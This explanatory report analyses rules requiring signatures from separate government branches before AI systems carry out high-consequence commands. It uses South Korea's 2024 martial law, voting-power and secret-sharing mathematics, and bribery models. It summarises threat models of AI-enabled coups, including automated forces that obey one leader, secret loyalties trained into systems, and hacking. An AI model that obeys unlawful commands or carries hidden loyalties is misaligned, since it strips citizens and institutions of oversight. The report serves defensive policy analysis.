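# Requiring Approval from Separate Branches of Government for High-Consequence AI Commands

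## What is a cross-branch approval rule, and why consider one for government AI?

Under a cross-branch approval rule, a government's AI systems carry out certain dangerous commands only after at least one person from each of several separate institutions, such as the executive, legislature, judiciary and military, has signed. A simpler safeguard is to require a fixed number of signatures, regardless of where they come from. No government is known to use the cross-branch version for AI commands, so the evidence comes from the mathematics of voting, political economy and older arrangements in which two branches had to agree before a state used force or spied on someone.

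Suppose an order would send several thousand armed, self-driving vehicles and drones into the capital to surround the parliament, and the law names twelve people who can approve it: three from the executive, three from the legislature, three judges and three military officers. Under a counting rule, any m of the n approvers can authorize the order, whatever institution they belong to. With n at twelve and m at four, three ministers and a general are enough. A cross-branch rule also requires at least four signatures, but they must include at least one from each institution, so the ministers and the general would still need a legislator and a judge to sign.

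In this report, a "command" is an instruction to a government AI system that takes effect only after the required approvals. If the command is to deploy AI-controlled vehicles, for example, they don't move until those approvals are given. A law that only requires officials to consult one another is weaker, as South Korea's 2024 martial law declaration showed.

### What human refusal has been worth

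On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and gave an order much like the one above, but to soldiers instead of machines. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling on his impeachment (unofficial English translation in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025), he had the defence minister send troops to the National Assembly, where some arrived by helicopter and some broke windows to get in. He told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out before they had a quorum.

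Many of the people ordered to carry this out stalled or avoided doing so. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), a colonel in the Capital Defense Command delayed the helicopters by more than forty minutes by refusing them entry to Seoul's airspace three times. The commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition under his own control. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers ordered to take servers from the election commission went to eat instant noodles at a convenience store, and a lawmaker credited them for the servers never leaving the building. But the resistance was uneven, and the Court found that troops at the commission confiscated phones and recorded the computer systems, and that police blocked access to parliament. Even so, it held that lawmakers could vote down martial law that night only because of "public resistance and the passive execution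 of duties" by soldiers and police.

The colonel's stated reason, according to The Diplomat, was that the mission had no clear objectives. The protection that night came partly from conscience and partly from vague orders, poor communication, and people wanting to know what they were being asked to do. An automated force might have no conscience and might not be slowed by these ordinary kinds of friction.

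Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. Its central concern is that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people with systems that obey one person, who would then have nobody left to persuade. Leaders would have respectable grounds for requesting such systems because they hold lawful authority, and a war scare could rush the systems into service before anyone had settled whose orders they should refuse. The whole army would not have to be automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

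This is a forecast, as no coup of this kind has happened. Forethought says the danger depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and on governments and militaries using it. The case for expecting such a coup rests on the mechanism, which also appears elsewhere in the literature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same check, the ability of individuals and whole security organisations to refuse orders, and also expects automation to weaken it. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites reports that the American military has already used the AI model Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in a conflict with Iran. Those reports describe AI assisting people who could presumably still have refused.

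*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that designers can give AI systems guidelines that permit or require them to refuse some commands, so obedience is a design choice. Forethought recommends building such refusals into military systems, but gives several reasons not to rely on them alone. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves judgments about legality to its human operators. Commanders may not trust a machine to judge an order whose legality is unclear. A leader with his own AI advisers could also disguise an unlawful order until the system accepted it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that nobody should build a weapon that is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey.

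An approval rule moves the chance to refuse from the many people who would carry out a command to a few people who must approve it first. One drawback is that an approver sees a request on a screen, whereas the brigade commander in Seoul could see the crowd in front of him. Another is that twelve approvers are far fewer than the soldiers and police who might have refused. But declining to sign is part of an approver's job, while a soldier who declines to march risks prison.

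The rule also leaves many risks unaddressed. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI: a command structure that gives one person too much control, secret loyalties that a developer has trained into the systems, hacking, and the covert building of a private robot force. Requiring signatures from separate branches helps with the first, but a hacked drone, for example, could act without them.

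### A bad command passes, or a good one fails

An approval rule can fail in two ways, and most disagreement about cross-branch rules is about how much of one failure a government should accept to avoid the other.

The first failure is that an illegitimate command goes through. An approving set is any group of approvers whose signatures are enough to authorize a command. In the example, three ministers and a general are an approving set under the four-of-twelve counting rule but not under the cross-branch rule. Collusion resistance is the difficulty of assembling a corrupt approving set, and it depends heavily on how the corruption spreads. In scattered corruption, someone bribes, threatens or deceives approvers one at a time, whichever institution they belong to. In capture, a single person or party gains control of all the approvers in an institution together. A rule that works well against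 one of these may do little against the other.

Requiring several approvers to come from different branches of government makes sense only if approvers from the same branch tend to fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a broad survey of AI failure modes, argues that the number of checks on a consequential AI action gives little assurance by itself, because checks that share a data source or a mistaken assumption can fail at the same moment. Its examples are mostly technical, but the same principle applies to government. Three ministers who owe their jobs to the same president are all vulnerable to pressure from that president, so requiring all three to sign adds less protection than the number suggests.

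The same passage adds that a designer must weigh urgency and the harm that delay could do. The second failure, deadlock, occurs when a legitimate command fails because the required approvals are refused or missing. For example, the same order might send the autonomous force to free a parliament seized by gunmen, with the three legislative approvers among the hostages. Under the cross-branch rule, those three are a blocking set, a group whose refusal or absence is enough to stop a command, so the gunmen holding them can stop the rescue. Under the four-of-twelve rule, the other nine approvers could authorize the rescue without them.

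Political scientists call a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a decision a veto player. A cross-branch rule makes every named institution a veto player. A rule that counts approvals from the same twelve people does this only if it requires at least ten, because nine of the twelve sit outside any one institution. Even below ten, a government can make a counting rule stricter by requiring a supermajority, a threshold well above half, such as eight of the twelve. Whether a supermajority protects as well as a signature from each institution, and how much deadlock it would cause, is partly a matter of arithmetic.

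These two failures are easier to define than to recognize in real commands, because the people involved disagree at the time about which commands are legitimate. Yoon maintained that an opposition-controlled parliament had paralysed the state with impeachments and budget cuts. The Constitutional Court accepted that his view of the Assembly's conduct deserved political respect, but unanimously found that no emergency existed. If his order had needed a lawmaker's signature, he would have called a refusal deadlock.

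### Four institutions, sometimes three branches

In many constitutions the armed forces belong to the executive, so the executive, legislature, judiciary and military make up three branches rather than four. Forethought observes that the head of state is often also the formal head of the military, which gives that person a lawful-sounding reason to demand that AI systems obey. Where the same leader also picks the military chiefs, six of the twelve approvers may answer to one person. That leader could satisfy the four-of-twelve rule with those six alone, but under the cross-branch rule they would supply only two of the four necessary signatures, and the leader would still need a legislator and a judge.

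Listing the military separately can still make sense, because officers have professional norms and legal duties that can conflict with a president's wishes. In South Korea, these restrained some officers but not others. The colonel and the brigade commander held back, but the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command asked the intelligence service to help locate politicians for possible arrest. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister who relayed the deployment order, later received thirty years in prison, and that the court said he had encouraged the president's decision. A military signature therefore adds some independence, but how much depends on who appoints the signatory and who can dismiss him.

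Sending a decision up the ranks is a different safeguard from requiring another branch's approval. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher levels of review, and that no AI output directly trigger force. Senior reviewers may well catch a junior officer's mistake, but they offer little protection against an unlawful order from the top because they all work for the person who gave it.

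### Approval before, review after

A cross-branch approval rule requires another branch of government to agree before a leader acts, whereas constitutions often let the leader act first and answer for it later. South Korea's law on martial law includes both kinds of check, so the declaration of martial law there in December 2024 is a useful comparison.

The checks required before the declaration of martial law failed. The law required the State Council, the Korean cabinet, to deliberate first and ministers to countersign the declaration. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, lists these among the procedural steps the president skipped. He did convene part of the cabinet. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he called in six members, summoned six more to make up a quorum, and began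 once four of the second group had arrived. He did not notify seven others. The president thus tried to reach a quorum by choosing whom to invite, and any rule that requires a set number of people has the same weakness if the person seeking approval can decide whom to ask. A cross-branch rule narrows that choice but doesn't remove it, because he could still seek out the most compliant of three judges.

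The checks that followed the declaration worked, some within hours and others over months. At around one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to lift martial law, and Yoon complied about three hours later, Egypt Independent reports. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months after the declaration. In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included denying ministers their right to deliberate and falsifying the proclamation to hide the lapse, according to AP's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

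Later review may not be enough. The vote was the only review that came in time to matter that night, and it depended on the forty minutes the colonel had won and on soldiers who did not press their advantage. A force that reached the chamber at once and followed its instructions exactly might have left no parliament able to vote. The missing countersignatures stopped nothing, because the helicopters could fly without them. A command in the narrow sense differs from the Korean arrangement in this respect. If the machines check for signatures before they move, a leader cannot skip the step and falsify the paperwork afterwards, as long as the check is sound. The drawback is that a justified order has to wait too, which is why review after the fact is attractive in a real emergency.

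### Approving an order and approving a system

Governments can also require approval earlier, before they buy or deploy an AI system. Forethought suggests that regulation could require this for certain dangerous deployments. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require military AI systems to meet standards for oversight, robustness and explainability before the government awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

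Approving a system is different from approving an order. The vehicles in the example could pass every test of safety and reliability and still carry out an unlawful command. But a cross-branch rule for commands presupposes some approval of the underlying system, because an approver looking at one order cannot tell whether the machines would really stay put if he refused. Somebody must have established that earlier, while engineers could still change the design. The time available also differs. A legislature can take months over a procurement and lose little by the delay, while an order to move a force into the capital may leave its approvers an hour, and deadlock is most dangerous for urgent orders of this kind.

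## How do counting signers and requiring one from each institution compare on paper?

Comparing three rules for the example's twelve approvers shows most of the differences between counting signatures and requiring them from each institution. The first rule requires signatures from any four approvers (4-of-12), the second requires them from any ten (10-of-12), and the third is the cross-branch rule.

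The comparison starts with the smallest approving sets, which are groups that can authorize a command but would fall short if any one member withdrew. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) calls them minimal winning coalitions and notes that a full list of them completely defines a voting system. A counting rule that requires any m of n people to approve has C(n, m) such groups, the number of ways to choose m people from n. Under the cross-branch rule, each group has one of three people from each of four institutions, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 groups.

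If a counting rule requires m of n approvers, any n − m + 1 refusals block a command because fewer than m approvers are left. Under the cross-branch rule, a command is blocked only when all three members of some institution refuse.

| Rule | Smallest approving sets | Smallest blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 12 | 4 people: C(12, 4) = 495 sets | 9 people: C(12, 9) = 220 sets |
| Any 10 of 12 | 10 people: C(12, 10) = 66 sets | 3 people: C(12, 3) = 220 sets |
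| One from each institution | 4 people: 3⁴ = 81 sets | All 3 members of one institution: 4 sets |

Four corrupt people can defeat the cross-branch rule, the same number as under 4-of-12, but they must include one from each institution. Only 81 of the 495 possible groups of four, about 16%, meet that condition. This would frustrate a plotter who came across four corrupt approvers by luck, but a plotter who can choose his targets looks for the person easiest to corrupt in each institution. Under 10-of-12 he would need ten people, wherever they work.

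The rules rank differently when one party captures whole institutions. Suppose it controls three of the four, and so nine of the twelve approvers. Under 4-of-12, it has more than twice the signatures it needs. The other two rules still hold, because the party is one signature short under 10-of-12 and missing an institution under the cross-branch rule. Recruiting one approver from the remaining institution would let it satisfy either rule.

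### The price of surviving the capture of three institutions

The two rules behave alike here because both prevent any three institutions from authorizing a command without the fourth. Any rule with this protection must require every approving group to include someone from each of the four institutions. The cross-branch rule requires only this, while any other rule with the same protection, such as 10-of-12, allows only some of the groups that the cross-branch rule allows. The cross-branch rule is therefore the least prone to deadlock of all the rules that withstand the capture of any three institutions, but also the easiest of them to defeat by corrupting people one at a time.

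This protection also gives each of the four institutions a veto. If no three institutions can authorize a command alone, the fourth can block it by refusing. The same is true of any rule that protects against the capture of any three institutions, however many signatures it counts. In the hostage example, 10-of-12 therefore fails just as the cross-branch rule does. A government that refuses to give the legislature a veto has to accept that the other three institutions can together authorize any command.

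### If approvers fail one at a time

Probabilities show how much these differences might matter. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a judge or a general would sign an unlawful AI command. Suppose corruption is fully scattered, so that each approver is corrupt with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others.

Under a counting rule, a corrupt approving set exists if at least m of the twelve approvers are corrupt. The chance of exactly j corrupt approvers is C(12, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ʲ. Summing this from j = m to 12 gives 2.6% for 4-of-12 and about 5 in a billion for 10-of-12. Under the cross-branch rule, a corrupt approving set exists if each of the four institutions has at least one corrupt member. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 for one institution of three members and 0.271⁴, or 0.54%, for all four institutions.

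The rules differ in their risk of deadlock. If everyone would sign a legitimate command but each approver has a 20% chance of being absent, the chance that enough approvers are present is 99.99% under 4-of-12, 55.8% under 10-of-12, and (1 − 0.2³)⁴, or 96.8%, under the cross-branch rule.

The cross-branch rule looks like a sensible compromise only when compared with a lax counting rule and a very strict one, because thresholds between those two do better. If any five of the twelve must sign, there is a 0.43% chance that a corrupt approving set exists and a 99.94% chance that enough approvers are present. Both figures are better than those of the cross-branch rule, and thresholds of six and seven also beat it on both. If approvers really did fail independently, a government could just require one or two more signatures and would have no reason to care which institutions they came from.

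The rule also has a weakness, which is that "a signature from the judiciary" requires only one judge to agree. Each judge in the example has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but the chance that at least one of the three is corrupt is 27.1%. Larger pools make this worse. With five approvers per institution, the chance of a corrupt approving set rises from 0.54% to 2.8%, while the chance that enough people are present improves only from 96.8% to 99.9%. With one approver per institution, the chance of a corrupt set drops to 1 in 10,000, but all four people are present only 41% of the time. If any member of a 300-seat parliament could sign for the legislature, a president would almost certainly find one willing to do so.

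### If approvers fail together

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold in a real government, and the ranking changes without it. Suppose again that all six executive and military approvers answer to the president. Each of the other six still has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt.

Under a 4-of-12 or 5-of-12 rule, this president needs nobody else. Under a two-thirds supermajority (8-of-12), he needs any two of the six legislators and judges, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 11.4%. Under the cross-branch rule, he needs one legislator and one judge, and the chance that at least one of each is corrupt is 0.271², or 7.3%. The cross-branch rule is also less prone to deadlock, since enough approvers are present 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for 8-of-12. Requiring nine signatures would cut the president's chance to 1.6%, but enough approvers would be present only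 79.5% of the time.

The case for requiring a signature from each institution depends on capture. Arithmetic can't show whether real institutions are captured together in this way, or whether all four tend to be, because that depends on parties, appointments and careers.

Members of an institution may also refuse together. Suppose that the three members of each institution always act as a bloc, and that each institution refuses a legitimate command with probability 0.1. The cross-branch rule then passes 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, of legitimate commands. The 10-of-12 rule passes the same share, because three willing institutions supply only nine signatures. The cross-branch rule loses the advantage it had in the absence example, 96.8% against 55.8%. That advantage came entirely from colleagues standing in for one another, which they can't do if they all refuse for the same reason. Under 4-of-12, any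 two willing institutions are enough, and 99.6% of legitimate commands pass.

If the blocs are corrupt instead, each with chance 0.1, the advantage of 10-of-12 disappears in the same way. Both it and the cross-branch rule have a 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, chance of failing, because each needs all four institutions. The chance of failure under 4-of-12 is 5.2%. When the members of each institution always act together, 10-of-12 and the cross-branch rule are the same rule, so the choice between them matters only to the extent that members sometimes act differently from the rest of their institution.

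A single cause could also corrupt all twelve approvers at once, such as one party controlling every institution or a forged intelligence report convincing everybody that an unlawful order was justified. If the chance of such a shared failure is 2%, and each approver is otherwise corrupt independently with probability 0.1 as before, the overall chance of a corrupt approving set rises from 0.54% to 2.5% under the cross-branch rule (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0054) and from 5 in a billion to 2.0% under 10-of-12. Without the shared failure, 10-of-12 was roughly a million times safer than the cross-branch rule. With it, the cross-branch risk is only about a quarter higher. No way of combining these twelve signatures can bring the risk below 2%, so past a certain point a government would gain more from making the shared failure less likely than from adding signatures.

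### Two variants

A government might object that a single judge is too weak a check, and require two of the three approvers in every institution. The smallest approving sets then have eight people, and there are again 81 of them. With scattered corruption, the chance that a corrupt approving set exists is 6 in ten million, and enough approvers are present 64.5% of the time. Compared with 10-of-12, this variant is less often stalled by absences and stronger against capture. A party that controlled three institutions would need two people from the fourth instead of one, and the chance of finding them falls from 27.1% to 2.8%. But any two colleagues in the same institution can block a command by refusing, which gives twelve blocking pairs, whereas 10-of-12 can lose any two people and still work.

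A government worried instead that one institution could stop everything could require an approver from each of at least three of the four institutions. Any of 108 three-person groups could then approve a command, and blocking one would take all the approvers from at least two institutions. This rule would allow the rescue of the captive parliament. When institutions act as blocs, it passes 94.8% of legitimate commands, compared with 65.6% when all four institutions must approve.

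This rule is much easier to corrupt, though. With scattered corruption, the chance that enough signers are corrupt to approve a command is 6.3%, higher than under 4-of-12, mainly because the rule requires only three signatures. Accepting any three of the twelve signers, with no institutional condition, would raise the chance to 11.1%. A president who controls the executive and the military needs one more signer from either of the other two institutions, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of their six signers is corrupt.

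The next table compares these rules with the three original ones, using the same illustrative chances as above. The last column is a measure from political sociology.

| Rule | Corrupt set exists, scattered corruption | Corrupt set exists, president holds executive and military | Enough approvers present | Legitimate commands passed by blocs | Coleman's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 12 | 2.6% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.93 |
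| Any 5 of 12 | 0.43% | 100% | 99.94% | 99.6% | 0.81 |
| Any 8 of 12 | 3 in a million | 11.4% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 0.19 |
| Any 10 of 12 | 5 in a billion | 0.13% | 55.8% | 65.6% | 0.02 |
| One from each institution | 0.54% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| Two from each institution | 6 in ten million | 0.08% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 0.06 |
| One from any three institutions | 6.3% | 46.9% | 99.96% | 94.8% | 0.92 |

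### Coleman's power to act

*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, by the sociologist James Coleman (1968), measures how far a body's voting rules allow it to act. The measure is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass, with each combination counted once. Coleman republished the work in 1971 as a book chapter, *Control of collectives and the power of a collectivity to act*.

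Twelve approvers can vote yes or no in 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Under 4-of-12, 3,797 of these authorize the command, which gives a power to act of 0.93. Under 10-of-12, 79 do, for a power to act of 0.02. The cross-branch rule requires at least one yes from each of the four institutions. Seven of the eight possible combinations of an institution's three votes include a yes, so 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations authorize the command, for a power to act of 0.59.

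Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilized it from the start, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act still further. The original Council needed seven votes out of eleven, including all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass, or 0.028, which is still higher than the score for the 10-of-12 rule.

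The measure equals the chance of approval if every approver tossed a coin. Real approvers don't decide that way, so it doesn't show how often a body will act. If each approver says yes to a legitimate command four times in five, the chance of approval is 55.8% under 10-of-12 and 96.8% under the cross-branch rule. Coleman wrote that this kind of analysis gives no basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input to a prediction. A body with a low score can still agree nearly every time if its members want the same things.

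Coleman also observed that coalitions inside a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how restrictive their own internal rules are. If the law requires one signature from each institution, but the three approvers in each privately agree not to sign unless two of them are in favour, the rule becomes the two-from-each variant. The power to act then drops from 0.59 to 0.06 without any change in the law. Conversely, if approvers under 10-of-12 always sign once a colleague in their institution wants to, the rule becomes the cross-branch rule and its score rises from 0.02 to 0.59. Anyone drafting such a law would need to know how approvers will respond to their colleagues, and ideally forbid them to sign out of courtesy.

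### What cryptographers add

Cryptographers have studied the same structures for decades to divide a secret, such as a launch code, so that only certain groups can reconstruct it. In *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993) call the family of groups that can do so an access structure. A counting rule is the special case in which only the size of the group matters. The paper also proves that a scheme exists for every family that fits its definition. The cross-branch rule meets the main condition, which is that adding people to a qualified group never disqualifies it.

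Counting signatures can't reproduce the cross-branch rule, even if judges or legislators get extra votes. Only a rule that names the institutions can ensure that all four take part. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved that no threshold, even with weights, can reproduce a rule under which A and B together or C and D together qualify, but no other pair does. Their argument also applies to the twelve approvers. Suppose that each has some number of votes and that a command passes at t votes. Take two separate approving sets, each with one minister, one legislator, one judge and one officer. Each set has at least t votes, so the eight people have at least 2t between them. Now regroup them, with the ministers and legislators in one group and the judges and officers in the other. At least one of these groups must have t votes or more, so it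 could authorize a command without the other two institutions.

Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, described rules of this kind and called them compartmented. In his example, a treaty requires two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one to agree before an action can go ahead. The action stays blocked until two Americans agree, however many Russians do. This is the two-from-each variant with two parties instead of four institutions. Simmons saw compartmented schemes as an extension of simple counting schemes, which generalize the two-man rule for nuclear weapons.

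Sometimes, though, a government wants to allow substitution. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons discussed the danger that an enemy destroys a headquarters before it can pass on the codes its subordinates need. One remedy is to let lower ranks act if more of them agree, for instance any two colonels or any three majors. Another is to let a superior commander release control to any two of the twelve officers at a missile battery during an alert. These arrangements keep a command possible when the people who normally approve it are dead or out of reach. The cross-branch rule is designed to prevent such substitution, since no number of generals can replace a missing legislator. A law could add an exception for emergencies, but whoever can declare the emergency can then remove the veto.

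Access structures list the groups that may authorize something. A later idea, the adversary structure, lists the groups that may be corrupt together. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, credits the idea and its name to earlier work by Hirt and Maurer. *Multivalued Consensus*, by Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), explains that the more common assumption, that at most t parties are corrupt, is a special case of it. The list suits the present problem better than a number because "at most six of the twelve are corrupt" treats every group of six alike, when the main worry may be the six who answer to the president.

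The drawback of a list is that it can be very long. Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, expect a list for 25 parties to contain about a million groups. Mizrahi and Wattenhofer proved that some adversary structures also force computer networks to exchange far more data to reach agreement. Neither problem is serious for twelve people and four institutions. Hirt and Tschudi also consider lists more realistic than thresholds when there are few parties, and necessary in some settings where the parties differ greatly in type.

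A government can also use such a list to check whether a satisfactory rule exists. Suppose it fears that any listed group might sign corruptly or refuse without good reason, so it wants a rule under which no listed group can authorize or block a command by itself. Such a rule exists exactly when no two listed groups together include all twelve approvers. If two groups did and one refused, only members of the other would remain. They would have to be able to authorize the command, or the refusal would block it, but the rule forbids a listed group from authorizing a command alone. If no two groups include everyone, the government can let any group authorize a command unless all its members belong to a single listed group. Hirt and Maurer proved a condition of the same form for a harder task, in which parties who distrust one another compute something together. There, no two listed groups may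 include everyone if corrupt parties only eavesdrop, and no three may if they actively cheat.

A government that fears both an alliance of the executive with the military and an alliance of the legislature with the judiciary therefore can't have such a rule, because those two alliances together include everyone. A government with narrower fears can have one. Suppose it worries about any three individuals acting together, and also about the executive and military acting together with at most one accomplice elsewhere. The resulting rule lets any four of the twelve authorize a command, provided at least two of them are legislators or judges.

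With the same illustrative chances as before, this rule has a corrupt approving set 1.9% of the time under scattered corruption, and 11.4% of the time if the president holds the executive and the military. Both figures are higher than under the cross-branch rule. But enough approvers are present 99.8% of the time, and when institutions act as blocs, the rule passes 98.8% of legitimate commands instead of 65.6%, because no single institution has a veto. The rule is vulnerable to an alliance the list left out. A president who also controls the three judges has nine signatures, three of them from judges, which is enough to approve the command. Under the cross-branch rule, he would still need a legislator.

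## When do separate institutions collude anyway?

The best-known argument that separate institutions will refuse to collude comes from James Madison. In the fifty-first of the *Federalist Papers*, a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed American constitution, he wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He thought laws dividing power would keep the branches apart only if officials also had a personal motive to resist one another. He therefore argued that a constitution should tie each official's interests to the powers of his office, so that a senator who wants influence, for example, will defend the Senate's powers.

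*Reforming Legislatures* (Facchini and Testa, 2009) quotes Madison's related argument for a second legislative chamber. If two distinct bodies must agree to any "schemes of usurpation or perfidy", corrupting one is no longer enough. The cross-branch rule extends this reasoning from two bodies to four.

The argument assumes that officials gain when their own institution is strong, that they value this more than anything a president could offer them, and that they share no loyalty that matters more to them than their institutions. These assumptions can fail. For example, a judge might approve the encirclement of parliament because she expects the courts to carry on as before, or because she expects a promotion. Economists have modeled officials who care about money, re-election and their own social group, and their models differ on when requiring a second signature helps.

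### What a signature from each institution would cost

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) considers officials who want to enrich themselves and voters who can punish them only at elections. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why elections alone leave room for theft. Suppose a ruler can take 100 from the treasury this term and lose office, or take a smaller amount every term and stay. He values each term at nine tenths of the one before, so taking 10 every term is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100. Voters can hold him to 10 by threatening to dismiss him if he takes more. If they insist on less, he does better by taking everything and leaving.

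Dividing power between an executive and a legislature can make this worse. If each can draw on the treasury without the other's approval, voters have two officials to satisfy, and in the same example they must let each take about 9, or 18 in total. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier paper by the same economists, warned of this "common pool" problem.

Voters do better if the two bodies must agree and have opposed interests. For example, one body might set the size of the budget while the other decides how to spend it. The body that sets the size gains little from a larger budget, because the other would direct the extra money elsewhere. It does better by keeping the budget small and pleasing the voters.

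A cross-branch rule requires the branches to agree, but it doesn't ensure that their interests conflict. Money that one body takes from a budget is unavailable to the other, whereas a successful coup can reward everyone who approved the command, because the plotter can give them offices and powers taken from those who didn't. The model's result would carry over only if a legislator or judge expected to be worse off if the unlawful command went through.

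Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, studied a market for votes. In this type of model, a lobby that wants a new law offers each legislator a payment for voting yes. A rival lobby sees the offers and makes its own, and each legislator takes the better one. The first lobby must therefore offer so much that its rival can't afford to buy enough votes to block the law. Myerson and Diermeier used the model to explain how legislatures organize themselves, and showed that a presidential veto or a second chamber can encourage a chamber to add further obstacles to its own decisions.

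The same game works with the twelve approvers. Suppose they have no views of their own, a president wants an unlawful command, and an opponent would spend up to $1 million to stop it. Under the cross-branch rule, the president can buy one approver in each institution, but he must pay each of them $1 million, for a total of $4 million. If he paid any of them less, the opponent could outbid him for that approver and stop the command. Under 4-of-12, the president can win with $1.33 million by paying all twelve approvers about $111,000 each. The opponent would have to win back nine of them to stop the command, which would cost the full $1 million.

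| Rule | Smallest group the opponent must buy | What the president must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 12 | 9 people | $1.33 million |
| Any 8 of 12 | 5 people | $2.4 million |
| Any 10 of 12 | 3 people | $4 million |
| One from each institution | All 3 in one institution | $4 million |
| Two from each institution | 2 in one institution | $6 million |
| One from any three institutions | All 3 in each of two institutions | $2 million |

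These prices apply only if the opponent knows about the command and has time to respond. If the request is secret, the president has no rival and pays only what each approver asks. Suppose the ministers would sign for nothing, any officer for $100,000, any legislator for $300,000 and any judge for $1 million. The president would then need $100,000 under 4-of-12, $900,000 under 8-of-12, $1.4 million under the cross-branch rule and $2.2 million under 10-of-12. The cross-branch rule helps here because he has to buy from the expensive institutions. But he needs only one judge, so if all three are willing to sell, they may undercut one another. Telling the opposition about a request before anyone signs could raise the price of corruption more than adding a signature would, though some military commands have to stay secret.

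Time pressure can also weaken approvers. Facchini and Testa modelled a lobby bargaining with legislators over the cost of a public project. The lobby makes the first offer, and after each rejection chance decides who makes the next one, for a limited number of rounds. Legislators get a good deal only if they can credibly threaten to reject a bad one. Approval by two chambers in turn uses up more of the available time, and near a deadline the threat can stop being credible. Contrary to Myerson and Diermeier, a second chamber can then make legislators cheaper to buy. When there is plenty of time, it can make them more accountable, depending on the procedure. A later version of the paper, *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (2016), keeps the result for decisions with hard deadlines.

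The real-world evidence for this is suggestive. Nebraska voted in 1934 for a single legislative chamber, which some people feared would become a lobbyist's paradise. Facchini and Testa cite data placing Nebraska among the least corrupt American states, but it differs from other states in many ways besides its legislature. The comparison with AI commands is also loose, since approvers sign or refuse and don't bargain over a budget. Still, an approver who receives a request last, with ten minutes left and three signatures already on it, is in a weak position to demand changes.

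### When a check makes bribery cheaper

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) tries to explain why voters in several Latin American countries supported constitutions that gave presidents more power. The model has a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislator. The poor want the government to tax incomes and give them the proceeds, and the rich don't. Politicians want money for themselves and also care about the income group they come from.

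Voters first decide in a referendum whether to have checks and balances, and then elect the president and legislator. Next, everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize, which happens with probability q. If they have, they offer bribes. Finally, the politicians set taxes, payments to citizens and the amount they keep for themselves.

Without checks, a president from the poor majority sets the highest possible tax, keeps as much as he wants and gives the rest to the poor. He already has the policy he likes best, so no bribe worth paying can change his mind. With checks, the legislator can redirect any money that politicians keep and would take it all for himself, so the president leaves none to take. This is good for the poor if the rich are disorganized. But if the rich are organized, they can bribe the president cheaply because he earns nothing extra from office.

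When politicians care enough about money, a bribed president gives the poor nothing. If the poor vote in the referendum to remove the checks, they lose the share of tax revenue that the president would keep, but if they retain the checks, they lose all the revenue with probability q. If an unchecked president would keep 20% of the revenue, for example, the poor prefer to remove the checks once q is above 20%.

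Acemoglu and colleagues also added a judge, making the model more like a rule that requires several approvers. If the judge can't be bribed and detects bribery with probability s, the chance that the rich get their way falls from q to (1 − s)q. If he always detects bribery but can be bribed, the rich have to pay both him and the president. If both care enough about the poor, the rich settle for a milder policy than they would have bought from the president alone. But if the judge comes from the rich minority, he needs no bribe, because he already wants the same policy they do. An additional approver therefore makes corruption more expensive only if he would object without a bribe.

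The evidence that voters think this way is indirect. Acemoglu and colleagues draw on speeches and earlier scholarship about Ecuador, Venezuela and Bolivia. Rafael Correa, who became Ecuador's president in 2007, told supporters that they had won the elections but that banks, old parties and the media still held power. He told Congress that his government was not for sale. None of the three countries' presidents is known to have argued that checks make politicians cheaper to buy, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't establish the mechanism. A cross-branch rule also differs from the checks in the model because it limits a president's actions but doesn't reduce his income.

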